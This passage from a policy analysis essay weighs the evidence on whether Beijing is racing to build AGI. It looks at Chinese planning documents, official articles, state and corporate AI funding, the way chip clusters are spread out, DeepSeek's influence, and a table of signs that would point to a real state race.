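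Chan also considers whether Beijing might be racing in secret. He notes that officials and state institutes use the term for AGI openly, and argues that a government hiding its interest would stop company bosses from talking about it. This is weak evidence against a secret race, because a state could hide a programme without banning a word that everyone already uses, and a ban would attract attention, as the missing physics papers did in 1942. Chan puts more weight on what Beijing does with chips, computing power and its best models, which is harder to disguise.

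His reading of the Chinese term has a weakness too. Like ChinaTalk, he cites the 2023 *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo's first mention of general AI as proof that the leaders meant a versatile tool. But the passage he quotes gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes it as generalising and drawing inferences as people do. Its example is a system that combines text, images and speech, which already existed. The article seems to treat a multimodal chatbot as an early form of humanlike intelligence. If so, the two meanings were less distinct than either side's argument requires.

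### What the plans ask for

Both sides cite China's AI+ programme as their main evidence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, told the audience that they "cannot find any words talking about AGI" in the programme, or about chips. He immediately added that the government understands the importance of both but was putting more emphasis on getting people to use AI, according to the full transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

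Gong was wrong about chips. The State Council (2025) asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and for research on new model architectures. He was right that the document doesn't discuss AGI, but it is a plan for spreading AI through farming, shops, schools and government offices, and such a plan might leave out AGI even if another government body were pursuing it.

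The targets call for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have a fully "intelligent" economy and society. These targets measure how many people use AI, and China could reach all of them with existing models, though Johnson describes them as milestones linked to AGI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, is a better test because it covers everything the state wants to do by 2030. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the Washington economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan, and noted military language such as storming "heavily fortified positions". *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called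 the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 top-ranked models. Both descriptions are fair, since the plan discusses AI at length but mostly for use in factories, hospitals and paperwork.

The planners did mention general AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). They told officials to "explore" paths for developing it, in a sentence that also encourages multimodal models, agents and robots. Elsewhere they used "explore" for ideas they had not committed to, such as lengthening compulsory education, whereas they wanted AI+ carried out "comprehensively". The "commanding heights" they told the country to seize were those of AI's industrial applications. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, noticed that the annual Government Work Report, published the same month, left out AGI. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth researching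 but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

This is more attention than the State Council gave general AI in 2017, when the phrase appeared once in a research list, so Johnson is right that official interest has grown. But general AI is still a research topic without a deadline, a budget or a named institution.

Officials could believe AI is exceptionally important without believing in AGI. *China's next five-year bet*, from the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, argues that the leadership sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. According to the writer Zhao Minglan, Xi put AI on a par with the steam engine, electricity and the internet when he spoke to ministers and provincial leaders in early 2026. That comparison ranks AI highly, but all three technologies spread to many countries, and none gave the first country to have it permanent control over the others.

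### Yu Xiaohui on machines that evolve

In May 2026 *Qiushi* published an article on frontier AI and the competition over it by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a think tank under the industry ministry. He wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化) and had reached human or even superhuman levels in some fields. He also presented AI as a way to win the "strategic initiative". The article could be read as strong evidence of a race.

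But Yu's evidence for "self-evolution" is that developers now release new versions of the top models every few weeks instead of every few months. He doesn't describe machines that design their own successors. He also thinks faster progress makes a lead easier to erase, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage think it makes a lead permanent. The cycles are so short, he says, that leading Chinese firms can often catch up with or overtake a key technology within one or two of them.

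### Where the money goes

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, the largest sum that people cite as evidence that the state is racing to build AGI. Officials from the main economic and technology ministries attended the launch, and the bank's chairman called large models a "strategic pillar" of national security.

| Source of money | Amount | Main purpose |
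|---|---|---|
| AI "megaproject" after the 2017 plan | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Industry ministry's general AI projects | 1,024 processors by 2025 | Data centres for general AI |
| Third round of the national chip fund | $47 billion | Domestic chipmaking |
| Bank of China, from January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Chips, data, algorithms, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials |
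| Alibaba, from early 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | Cloud and AI hardware |

Most of these figures come from ChinaTalk's debate. The Bank of China's promise averages about $28 billion a year, while the American Stargate project, which is meant to build computing power for AGI, intended to spend $100 billion a year. The bank planned to provide the money partly through loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, so borrowers will have to repay some of it. The sceptic in that debate adds that state banks avoid risk and will prefer mature technology to betting on AGI.

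Alibaba is the only large spender in the table whose chief has named AGI as his ultimate goal, and it is a private company. It planned to spend $17.5 billion a year, more than it had been spending, but Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

These comparisons date from early 2025, and no later total for state money aimed at AGI has come to light. The newer figures cover technology more broadly. Paul Triolo wrote in DigiChina's forum that Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology firms by the end of 2025, and that in March 2026 some big banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. The 10 trillion yuan in China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* is the expected size of AI-related industries under the plan, not a budget.

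China's core AI industry was on course to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Guiyang Evening News' *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026) ("The outlook for AI in China"). The State Council's 2017 target was 1 trillion yuan by 2030. If statisticians still define the industry the same way, China passed its target five years early, so officials had little reason to think their existing approach to supporting AI was failing.

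### Scattered chips

Training the largest models takes many chips working closely together, but China's are spread out. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. If all of them had been suitable for such training, they could have filled ten clusters of 100,000, the size American companies were building. Instead they went to many smaller data centres, which were often underused.

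ChinaTalk's believer replies that China would build huge clusters if export controls allowed it to buy enough chips. China was still short of computing power in August 2026, when China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, listed the shortage among the obstacles to AI's growth. But a shortage would give a government that wanted AGI more reason to concentrate its chips.

Beijing is trying to bring order to this sprawl, an effort that outsiders could mistake for the start of a crash programme. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that local governments rushed to build data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. The Five-Year Plan restores central control over where new ones go and extends a national network that sends work to centres with spare capacity. She sees these measures as a way to get more out of China's existing hardware. Such a network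 suits many separate jobs, but a single very large training run would need the chips in one place.

The planners do want officials to "study the case for" building ultra-large computing clusters, but have not decided to build them. If the study leads to a cluster reserved for one or two laboratories, that would be the strongest evidence so far for Johnson's reading.

### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 that came close to the best American systems at a much lower cost. Within weeks DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The release probably also led to the Politburo's study session on AI that April.

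DeepSeek changed the minds of some investors as well. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024. By February 2025 he said that DeepSeek almost made him believe in it. Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan plan around the same time. DeepSeek may not have prompted the Bank of China's programme, because the bank launched it in the same month that R1 came out and must have prepared most of it earlier.

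Officials responded with more enthusiasm for using AI. Liang discussed the 2025 Government Work Report with Li, and the report promoted "the extensive application of large AI models" and the AI+ initiative, which had also been in the previous year's report. Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD, which all make hardware, got the best seats at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. Companies soon added DeepSeek's model to products ranging from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners.

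Chinese experts mostly drew a lesson about efficiency from DeepSeek. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who helped to convene the international safety dialogues, told Guiyang Evening News that DeepSeek marked a turn towards lighter models, smarter designs and lower prices, although he thought scale still mattered. Yu drew the same lesson about efficiency in *Qiushi*. Now that China has learned to do well with fewer chips, it has less reason to stake everything on a giant cluster.

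DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, therefore explains much of the rise in official attention since 2025. It made front pages around the world, so Xi did not need to read an American essay to learn that AI mattered. DeepSeek did build on ideas that American laboratories had demonstrated first, but that foreign influence came through products and published research, as it had with ChatGPT.

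### Signs of a real state race

Chan proposed three signs that would show Beijing had begun to race. ChinaTalk proposed another, a drastic centralisation of resources together with a change of tone. The table adds two more that follow from the evidence on plans and money.

| Sign | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Buying as many advanced foreign chips as possible | In February 2026 Beijing was still limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers |
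| Taking over companies' computing power for one project | No sign by February 2026, and none reported since |
| Keeping the best models secret | Laboratories reported no pressure in mid-2026, but Beijing was reportedly considering export limits |
| Setting a deadline for a level of AI ability | The AI+ targets for 2027 and 2030 measure use |
| Giving large sums to a few laboratories | State money is spread over many industries |
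| Leaders describing AGI as a contest with one winner | No published example |

Chip imports have become harder to interpret. When Washington was willing to sell Nvidia's H200, Beijing hesitated to buy it, which showed that Beijing cared more about its own chip industry than about speed. Since Washington tightened its limits in November 2026, low imports may only mean that China cannot buy the chips.

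The third sign, China's promotion of open models that anyone can download, is the most likely to change soon. A country that wanted to stay ahead would not give its best work to its rivals. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found Chinese laboratory leaders confident that the openness would continue, and Xi praised open source again at the same Shanghai conference. Asia Society thought the openness might be less durable than the laboratory leaders believed, because of the reports that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on advanced models.

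Restrictions alone would not prove a race to AGI. Beijing might impose them for fear that foreigners would use Chinese models to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, the kind of threat the minister of state security wrote about in September. Companies may also close their models to make money, and Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan would stop Alibaba from doing so. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives both the pursuit of AGI and the technology's military importance as reasons for America's closed approach, and the same two reasons would be hard to tell apart in China. Closed models combined with a single large cluster would be much stronger evidence of a race.

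Officials' beliefs might change before any of this happens. Beijing can accept trailing as long as it expects to catch up within one or two generations of models, as Yu expected in May. Qing Yuan's November article in *Qiushi* used the idea of self-improving AI to argue for caution, but an official who accepted that idea could also conclude that China might be unable to close the next American lead.
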